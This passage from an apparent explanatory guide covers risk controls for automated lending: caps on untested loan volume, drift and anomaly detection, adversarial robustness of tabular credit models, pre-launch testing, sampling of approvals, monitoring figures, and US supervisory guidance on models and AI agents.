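Lenders in this position sent few additional applications to people, and the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take months to train. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters. Lenders also could not quickly correct their models, because retraining requires repayment records from the new conditions. The gap in defaults narrowed again within three years, which fits with lenders gradually retraining their models.

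### Why a cap on each loan does not limit this loss

Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans of €5,000 automatically, each at or below its amount threshold. The lender loses 60% of the amount when a borrower defaults. If the default rate is 3 percentage points higher than the model predicts, the extra loss is

10,000 × €5,000 × 60% × 3% = €900,000

Neither the threshold nor a cumulative limit for each customer stops this, as with the hundred bad approvals in the first example. Lowering the threshold to €2,500 would not help if the lender then made 20,000 loans.

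Such a loss would be almost impossible if defaults were independent of each other. At a default rate of 2%, the lender expects 200 defaults, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 30. A rise of 3 percentage points would mean 500 defaults, which only a common cause can produce, such as a recession that affects many borrowers at once or a model that makes the same error about all of them. Human underwriters also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one on the same day.

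With the earlier profit margin of 4%, the lender expected to earn €1.36 million on these loans after defaults. At a default rate of 5% it earns €400,000, and above 6.25% it loses money.

### Limits on the automated total

A lender can limit this kind of loss with a cap on the total it lends automatically before it knows how the loans are performing. If *L* is the share lost after a default and Δ*p* the largest unnoticed rise in defaults that the lender wants to survive, then

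largest untested total = acceptable loss / (*L* × Δ*p*)

To keep the loss from a 3-point rise below €300,000, the lender could have at most €16.7 million in automated loans that are too recent to judge, or about 3,300 loans of €5,000. Once the lender reaches that total, the gate sends new applications to manual review until older loans have a repayment record.

The limit constrains the lender even in ordinary times. A lender that makes 1,000 such loans a month and needs six months to notice trouble would always have 6,000 untested loans. It must lend less, review more of them manually, or accept a possible loss of €540,000.

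Separate limits for each industry or region are cheaper and address a more specific risk. If hotel and restaurant workers can receive at most €2.5 million of the €50 million, even a 30-percentage-point rise in their default rate costs the lender only €450,000. The lender has to record each borrower's industry and guess in advance which groups might default at the same time.

The evidence on such limits is indirect. It comes from *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021), a working paper on a US platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. In March 2020, applications doubled from a year earlier, but the chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4%. Typically, a lender carried on at its February pace and then stopped almost completely. The paper attributes this mainly to funding. The lenders depended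 on credit lines and investors, whose contracts could cut off the money once too many existing loans were overdue. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally stopped first.

These contracts worked like a portfolio limit, since they could end lending whatever the models recommended. But they were crude, because the chance of an offer fell by similar proportions for strong and weak applicants, at a time when many businesses urgently needed money.

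*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025), the published version of the study, gives the models a larger role in explaining the halt in lending. It suggests that lenders kept using their models unchanged until they recognised that the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. In both accounts, lenders went from normal lending to almost none with hardly any change in loan terms in between. A lender that sets its own limit can add intermediate steps, such as smaller automatic loans at 70% of the limit and manual review at 100%.

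### Detecting unfamiliar applications

Another approach is to send applications that differ from the model's past data to manual review. The simplest version compares whole groups of applications with that data. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a credit model that serves more than 100 million users and whose developers continuously compare recent data with data from the training period.

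Better models don't remove the need for this. Tabular foundation models, a recent type, learn from many tables and can then make predictions on a new one without retraining. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them on three datasets, and all nine became less accurate when the new cases differed from the old ones. Models trained on real tables did better overall than those trained on artificial ones, but they lost about as much accuracy.

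Ideally, a lender would detect each unfamiliar application separately, but Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *CCD* that this is difficult. They tested 17 detectors on 14 tables, none of them about credit. Each detector had to flag rows from a category missing from the past data and accept ordinary rows. The best detector, which they designed, scored a random unfamiliar row above a random ordinary row 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar rows, it also flagged 50.3% of the ordinary ones.

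If a lender used a detector with those error rates on 1,000 applications a day, 10 of them unfamiliar, it would catch nine or ten of the unfamiliar ones and needlessly refer about 500 others. Reviewing those 500 at 30 minutes each would take 250 hours a day. The detector can help analysts choose which referred cases to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to be the only basis for referral.

Many false alarms arise because detectors flag new people as new kinds of case. On one dataset of recorded gestures, a model's confidence on known gestures was 98% for people in its training data but only 51% for new people, lower than the 76% it gave to gestures of a kind not in that data. This is a serious problem for lenders, since many applicants are new customers. Wu and colleagues reduce it by leaving some known people out of the model's training data and scoring their rows as if they were new,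 which shows how ordinary new people score. A lender should at least test a detector on customers who were not in the model's training data, because tests on customers who were overstate how well it works.

Sending unfamiliar applicants to manual review also has drawbacks for them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people from groups with little credit data are more likely to get uncertain predictions. If uncertainty triggers manual review, they wait longer, and the decision depends more on which loan officer reviews their application. A lender should compare waiting times and approval rates between groups before it relies on such a rule.

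Many differences between new and old applications are harmless. A lender that starts advertising to teachers will receive unusual applications, but the model may assess them perfectly well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect only the harmful changes, using a batch of new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. For a lender, the method would work like this:

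1. Take some past loans with known outcomes and a batch of new applications.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the model to stay right about the past loans while reversing its own predictions for the new applications.
3. Measure its error on the past loans. If the new applications resemble the old ones, the two aims conflict and the error stays high. If they differ in a way that matters, the model can do both and the error falls.
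4. Raise an alarm if the error is lower than in nearly all trial runs with ordinary batches.

On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful changes and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. With 99 trial runs and a 5% alarm level, the false alarm rate should be at most 6%. However, that guarantee requires fixed settings, and in the main comparison Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using data they knew had changed. Their proof that the method detects harmful changes covers only extreme ones. The alarm also applies to the whole batch, so a lender could use it to decide when to be more careful, but not which applicants to refer to manual review.

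These detectors might not have helped in March 2020. Khoei found no significant change in borrowers' incomes, in how often they had a co-borrower, or in how often lenders verified their income and employment. A method that uses only application data can't detect a change that first appears in repayments.

### Lowering the threshold when conditions change

A lender that knows conditions have worsened can refer more loans without waiting for its model to catch up. The break-even formula shows how far the threshold should move. With the earlier review cost and error rates, the threshold was €9,900 at a 2% default rate. If the rate rises to 5%, the threshold falls to

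€40 / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.04) ≈ €3,050

All 10,000 loans of €5,000 are now worth reviewing. The reviews would prevent a net loss of about €655,000 and cost €400,000, saving the lender €255,000 overall. But they would take 5,000 hours, which is 143 working days for analysts who have 35 hours a day between them, and the emergency might be over by then. The car lenders that moved only 2.6% of their loans to manual review had the same difficulty.

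Changing the terms of automatic loans is faster because it requires no analysts. If the lender offers at most €3,000 automatically and all 10,000 applicants accept, the extra loss falls from €900,000 to €540,000. Khoei thinks the underwriters did roughly this, one loan at a time. The lender can prepare emergency settings in advance, with a lower maximum, a shorter repayment period and stricter score cutoffs, and decide who may activate them. The trigger should include outside news, such as a lockdown or the closure of a large local employer, because the lender's own default figures arrive too late.

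Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, examined whether a lender should adjust its model all the time or only when its data cross some limit. They used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Each year from 2010, they measured how much the applications had changed, how well the model ranked borrowers, and how accurate its probabilities were. Their rule left the model alone if the applications had hardly changed. It corrected the probabilities if the change was moderate and the probabilities had become inaccurate, and it retrained the model if the change was large.

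The selected version cost about 73% less than retraining every year, and its performance varied less from year to year, but it ranked borrowers slightly less well. This supports acting on clear signals, although the study changed the model and not the number of referrals. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the limits after seeing how much the applications had changed in all nine years, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. Their performance measures require known outcomes, so the rule would have reacted slowly to a sudden shock.

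### Inputs designed to mislead the model

Some people may deliberately look for inputs that a model misjudges. Researchers testing credit models have found inputs that satisfy every domain rule and still change the decision. Input checks alone therefore can't stop such inputs, so it matters how far other defences help.

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds misleading examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the model's training data. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested it in *TabularBench* on five types of neural network, using 1.2 million loans from the US platform Lending Club. The table shows the share of cases each model got right.

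| Model | Ordinary data, standard training | Misleading inputs, standard training | Ordinary data, adversarial training | Misleading inputs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*TabularBench* (2024) found that five models with standard training performed similarly on ordinary data, but one withstood misleading inputs far better than the others. Adversarial training greatly improved two of the models, barely helped a third and made the other two much worse. A lender therefore can't assume that this defence will work on its own model because it worked on someone else's, and has to measure accuracy on both ordinary and misleading data after applying it. The researchers also added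 artificial loans to the training data, but no method of generating them was best for every model.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also used Lending Club loans and compared adversarial training with a form of input validation. It scored how well a neural network ranked bad loans above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and because 20% of the loans were bad, a random ranking would score about 0.20. The network scored 0.308 on ordinary data and 0.105 on misleading inputs, which is worse than random. Adversarial training raised the score on misleading inputs to 0.316.

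On the loans, input validation replaced unusually high or low numbers with less extreme ones, and the score stayed at 0.105. Averaging the network with two other models raised it only to 0.108. In similar tests on two sets of card payments, input validation lowered the score, while adversarial training raised it modestly. Tighter range checks therefore seem unlikely to solve the problem.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that small, plausible changes to the inputs raised the expected loss on a loan portfolio by about 5%, and that adversarial training undid much of the damage. For the lender with 10,000 loans and a 2% default rate, a 5% increase would add €30,000 in losses, far less than the €900,000 from a 3-point rise in defaults. The comparison is rough because the 5% figure comes from one small neural network and one limit on how far the inputs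 could change.

These tests mostly assume an opponent who knows the model in detail, so they are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary applicant could do. Zeng and colleagues also found that misleading inputs succeeded much less often on one set of payments when the opponent could change only the fields a customer controls. The same restriction didn't help on the loan data, because the model relied heavily on fields borrowers fill in themselves. A lender can reduce this risk by giving more weight to credit bureau records and bank data, which applicants can't edit.

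## Testing the gate and monitoring it in use

A lender's policy may be to refer loans above €5,000 while its code refers loans of €5,000 or more. Nobody would notice the mismatch until analysts started receiving requests for exactly €5,000. Tests before launch can find most such errors with little effort. Other errors appear only once real cases arrive. The most expensive are cases that the gate should have referred but didn't, so analysts never see them in their queue.

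### Tests before launch

A test consists of a record and the result the gate should return for it. The tester should work out that result from the lender's policy before running the program, because a result worked out from the code will only confirm what the code already does. The policy therefore has to be exact. A tester can check "refund at most €50 per conversation" but not "use good judgement about refunds".

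The first tests use values just below, at and just above each limit. In each row below, the record passes every other rule.

| Limit | Values to submit | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Loans above €5,000 go to manual review | €4,999.99, €5,000.00, €5,000.01 | Approve, approve, refer |
| Automatic approval only below a 5% chance of default | 4.99%, 5.00%, 5.01% | Approve, refer, refer |
| Stated income within 20% of a €2,600 salary | €3,119.99, €3,120.00, €3,120.01 | Accept, accept, ask again |
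| Weekly limit of €5,000, with €3,800 already paid | €1,199.99, €1,200.00, €1,200.01 | Pay, pay, refer |

The weekly limit also has a time boundary, so the policy must specify whether a payment made exactly seven days ago still counts. Totals need their own tests because many programs store decimal fractions in binary and round them slightly. Adding 0.10 three times can then give slightly more than 0.30, so a total exactly at its limit can appear to exceed it. Storing amounts as whole numbers of cents avoids this.

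The next tests swap units, for example by submitting euros as cents or years as months. A short calculation predicts which swaps a range check will miss. If a mistake multiplies or divides a valid number by *k*, the range check catches it every time only when

highest permitted value / lowest permitted value < *k*

The largest permitted loan, €25,000, is 50 times the smallest, €500, so confusing euros with cents (*k* = 100) always produces a number outside the range. The longest permitted term, 84 months, is only 14 times the shortest, 6 months, so confusing years with months (*k* = 12) sometimes goes unnoticed. For example, a borrower who wants seven years and types "7" gets seven months. Raising the minimum to eight months would catch all such errors. Monthly income has no such protection because its lowest permitted value is zero.

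To test for missing fields, the tester removes each required field in turn, in each way that it might be missing in a real system: absent, empty, filled with a space or filled with "N/A". Five required fields give 20 test records, and none should reach the model with a number that the program substituted for the missing value.

The tester then switches off the model and submits an application that the model would normally approve. The gate should refer the case to manual review. It should do the same when the model takes a minute to answer, returns 4 instead of 0.04, or returns another applicant's score. If the gate is down, the payout program should pay nothing. The tester should continue these tests after the service recovers, since a backlog of repeated requests can cause double payments. The tester should also leave one referral untouched until its time limit expires, to confirm that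 the program doesn't approve it.

Finally, the lender replays past cases to count how many the gate would have referred, and how many loans it would have approved that later defaulted. The replay should cover the whole process and use only the data available on the day of each application, because later corrections would make the gate look better than it is. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large banks, warns that testing a scoring model in isolation leaves out how far other rules and human decisions limit or override it.

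The replay should also include known incidents. A payment firm can submit a batch of prizes in the wrong currency, as Bithumb did, and then submit the same batch at a tenth of the size, because a rule written after an incident often stops only an exact repeat. It can also repeat the Citigroup order with the price feed switched off.

A programmer can look for gaps in the tests by breaking a rule on purpose, such as by changing "above" to "at or above", and rerunning them all. If every test still passes, none of them checks an amount exactly at the threshold.

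### A trial run

In a trial run, the gate receives live cases and records what it would decide, while the existing process makes the real decisions. The people making those decisions shouldn't see the gate's results, or they may follow them.

Suppose analysts decide 1,000 applications a day, and the gate runs beside them for ten working days. The figures are invented.

| Gate's recorded decision | Analysts approved | Analysts refused |
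|---|---|---|
| Approve | 6,900 | 100 |
| Refer | 500 | 300 |
| Refuse | 200 | 2,000 |

The 100 applications that only the gate would have approved may be problems the gate would miss. The 200 that only the analysts approved may be good borrowers whom the gate would turn away. Reading all 300 files would take about 150 hours. Whoever reads them should not know whether the gate or the analysts approved each application, because the analysts may have been wrong.

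The 200 loans are especially valuable because they will show the lender whether these borrowers repay. Once the gate is live, it will refuse similar applicants, and the lender will get no more of this evidence. The lender should therefore follow these loans for at least a year.

A trial run can't show how people will respond to the gate, because borrowers have no reason to stay below a threshold that isn't in force and no queue of referrals builds up. It is safer to launch in steps, raising the limit for automatic decisions from €1,000 to €2,500 and then to €5,000, so that the potential loss on each loan is smaller while the lender is still learning how the gate performs.

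### Why the referral queue cannot reveal missed cases

After launch, analysts see only the cases that the gate refers. The lender can learn a lot from these cases about needless referrals, but nothing about the bad cases that the gate missed. If the gate stops referring bad cases, it looks more efficient because its queue gets shorter.

U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts that its software for detecting money laundering could send to investigators. According to FinCEN (2018), the bank's tests indicated that the caps caused it to miss large numbers of suspicious transactions, but it ended the tests instead of removing the caps. The Justice Department found that the bank had employed only 32 investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets, and that it had not independently validated the software.

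If a lender raises its threshold because analysts are short of time, it reviews fewer cases. The break-even calculation may justify this, but only while the lender keeps tracking the cases it no longer reviews.

### Sampling automatic approvals

To find missed cases, the lender can give a random sample of automatic approvals a full manual review. An approval counts as an error if it broke the lender's policy or relied on false information, such as a forged payslip. A default alone doesn't make an approval an error, because some sound loans go bad.

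Suppose the lender reviews 300 approvals and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − *e*)<sup>300</sup>

At an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. A lender with an error rate of 1% or more would thus see a clean sample less than one time in 20. Setting the chance at exactly 5% gives the limit:

*e* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.99%

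The lender can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the lender would need a clean sample of

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of automated decisions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. A sample of 300 gives a bound of 1% and takes 150 hours to review at 30 minutes per case. A sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.1% but takes 1,500 hours, or 43 working days for analysts with 35 hours a day between them. Most lenders would do better to accept the 1% bound and keep the amount limit for automatic decisions low.

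One error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. The lender should fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable invalidates the calculation.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The lender can measure the share they recognise by adding past cases that it knows to be bad to the sample. It should also mix the sample into the ordinary queue without a label, to avoid automation bias.

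Most approvals are small, so a simple random sample contains few of the loans that could cost the most. The lender can review more of the large ones, provided that it adjusts the result. Suppose 10% of automatic approvals are above €4,000. The lender reviews 150 of these and finds 6 errors, or 4%. It also reviews 150 smaller loans and finds 3, or 2%. The overall error rate is

10% × 4% + 90% × 2% = 2.2%

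and not the 3% that 9 errors in 300 would suggest. The random reviews that deter people from adjusting applications can form part of this sample if the lender weights them in the same way.

Sampling works less well for payment fraud. If 0.033% of payments were fraudulent, the lender's sample of 300 would probably contain none, and a firm would need to sample about 9,100 payments for a 95% chance of including at least one. However, customers usually report payments they didn't make, so a payment firm learns about much of its fraud without a sample.

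### Late defaults and refused applicants

A review can show that an approval was careless, but testing the model's probabilities requires comparing them with actual repayment, which the Federal Reserve calls "outcomes analysis". For loans this takes months, and a growing lender can easily misread the early results. Suppose 2% of loans default within a year, but none in the first six months. A lender with 1,000 year-old loans and 3,000 less than six months old will have seen 20 defaults among 4,000 loans, an apparent default rate of 0.5%.

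The lender should instead compare loans of the same age. For each month's new loans, it can count how many borrowers missed one of the first three payments. This count is an imperfect guide to default, but it is available much sooner. Small changes are still hard to detect. Among 1,000 loans with a 2% default rate, chance alone will often produce anything from 16 to 24 defaults, so a rise to 2.5% would be hard to distinguish from chance, though a rise to 5% would be obvious.

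The lender has no repayment data on applicants it refused, so its records will never show that the model wrongly refuses a whole group of good borrowers. Credit bureau data may show that some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those lenders may have chosen the better applicants from the group.

A more direct method is to approve a few applicants at random from just beyond the cutoff. At the earlier margin and loss rate, a €1,000 loan to an applicant with an 8% chance of default loses €11.20 on average, so 300 such loans would cost about €3,360. If 12 of the borrowers defaulted instead of the predicted 24, the true default rate would probably be below the 6.25% at which lending breaks even, and the cutoff would be too strict. The lender must check that consumer credit law allows these loans, and shouldn't include applicants who clearly can't afford them.

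### Figures to watch

Operational figures change within days, long before any loan defaults. In the table, an analyst overturns a referral by departing from the model's recommendation.

| Figure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases referred | New kinds of applicant, or a faulty data feed | A rule has stopped working, or people have learned to avoid it |
| Share of referrals overturned | The model has become less accurate | Analysts copy the model, or the gate refers too many easy cases |
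| Age of the oldest case in the queue | Too few analysts, or difficult cases that nobody picks up | Spare capacity, or hurried reviews |
| Share of soft warnings dismissed | Too many false alarms, or people who don't read them | Better warnings, or people who change a figure until the warning disappears |
| Failures of each rule | A change in the form or in another firm's data format | Someone has switched off the rule, or a program now fills in missing values |

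Every change in the table has at least two possible causes, so the lender needs a second figure to tell them apart. For example, the share of referrals that analysts overturn might fall from 20% to 5%. If the average review has also shortened from 30 minutes to 12, the analysts are probably copying the model's decisions. If reviews take as long as before, the gate may be referring cases that don't need review.

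With 1,000 applications a day and a referral rate of 8%, normal variation will usually keep the number of referrals within about 9 of 80. A day with 90 needs no explanation, but a day with 120 does. The total can also hide faults that offset each other. If one rule stops working and refers 30 fewer cases, while a faulty data feed causes another to refer 30 more, the total is still 80. Counting the cases that fail each rule reveals both problems.

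If no record ever fails a rule, the rule may be working well or not running at all. Every morning, the lender can check by submitting a harmless test record that should fail the rule. Checking that the servers are running is not enough. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* points out that an AI system can operate normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions.

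Some figures should trigger an automatic stop, or circuit breaker. A lender that normally approves 700 loans a day could halt automatic approvals at 1,000 and send further cases to manual review until a named manager restarts them. This limits the damage from a sudden fault. Slow changes require regular checks, such as a monthly test for amounts bunching below the threshold.

### Changing a limit

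The lender should require one person to propose each change to a limit and another to approve it. Neither should earn anything from the volume of loans. The software has to enforce the two-person approval, and the same procedure should apply to programmers, who could otherwise change the limit directly in the code.

If fraud suddenly rises, a single manager on duty should be able to lower the threshold immediately so that more cases go to manual review. This may overload the analysts, but the lender can reverse that mistake more easily than it can recover bad loans.

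The record of a temporary change might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Amount above which loans go to manual review |
| Change | From €5,000 to €6,000 |
| Reason | Two analysts are on leave |
| Proposed by | Head of manual review |
| Approved by | Head of credit risk |
| Start and expiry | 14 December 2026 to 4 January 2027 |
| Expected effect | Referrals fall from 80 to about 65 a day |
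| Extra check | Random review of 10% of loans between €5,001 and €6,000 |

The change is easy to check against its expected effect. If referrals fall to 40 a day, something else has changed too. The program should never overwrite old entries and should store the version of the rules with each decision, so that the lender can explain months later why it refused an applicant.

On the expiry date, the program should automatically restore the old limit, so that a loosened limit doesn't stay in place for two years, as one did at Citigroup. Extending a change should require a new approval based on the results so far. A second extension suggests the change isn't temporary, and the lender should then recalculate the threshold. The change in the example expires on a Monday so that analysts are at work when the extra referrals return.

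After any change, the lender should rerun the pre-launch tests and replay recent cases under the new limit. It should do the same when a supplier updates the model or an agent gains new powers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. Raising an agent's refund limit from €50 to €500 is an example of such a change.

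### The gap in US supervision

SR 26-2 is the April 2026 guidance on model risk for US banks. For models within its scope, it describes validation before first use, monitoring, and critical review by independent experts. That scope excludes much of the gate and the newest systems that the gate controls.

| Part of the system | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Statistical model that predicts default | Yes |
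| Rule that refers every loan above €5,000 | No |
| Threshold calculated from predicted losses | Unclear |
| Agent that uses a language model to propose refunds | No |
| Fixed cap on that agent's refunds | No |

The guidance excludes plain rules because they are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It also excludes generative AI (such as language models) and agents because they are new and changing quickly. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for both groups. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise concludes that these tools are not exempt from supervision.

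The gap is also smaller than it looks, because SR 26-2 isn't binding even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from managing model risk poorly.

It is debatable whether a threshold derived from a loss model counts as a model itself. The break-even formula uses default probabilities and expected losses, so the threshold's design clearly relies on economic theory, and the exclusion for rule-based software doesn't seem to apply. But a model must also be complex and produce estimates, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic. Dividing €40 by 0.00404 is simple arithmetic, and comparing a loan with the result produces a decision, not an estimate.

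The guidance is most naturally read as covering the default model, with the threshold as one of the model's uses. This reading is clearest when the threshold varies with each applicant's score, and weaker for a fixed €5,000 limit derived from average losses. A bank can avoid most of the uncertainty by documenting the threshold with the model that supplies its figures and recalculating it whenever that model changes.

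*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would request information on model risk and banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. In a separate request about examinations of banks' technology, the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

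CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that in June examiners asked banks where they used AI in lending and whether they could shut it off. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October the questions covered the limits on AI agents, who approves their actions and whether banks can audit them.

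Two sets of instructions for examiners followed the April guidance. In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of those banks have far less than the $30 billion in assets at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant.

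On 4 November, the OCC published its own framework for AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence". The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, but under it, risk depends on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners could apply the same reasoning to a gate that releases money.

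The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects closer attention to payment agents and to systems that release payments held for suspected fraud. The firm also mentions circuit breakers and tested fallback procedures among the controls for agents.

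The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it indicates what evidence an examiner may find useful. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, in testable terms, before launch and after any material change. An action outside those boundaries may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. By that standard, if the software approves a €5,500 loan when its limit is €5,000, the gate has failed, even if the borrower repays the loan in full.
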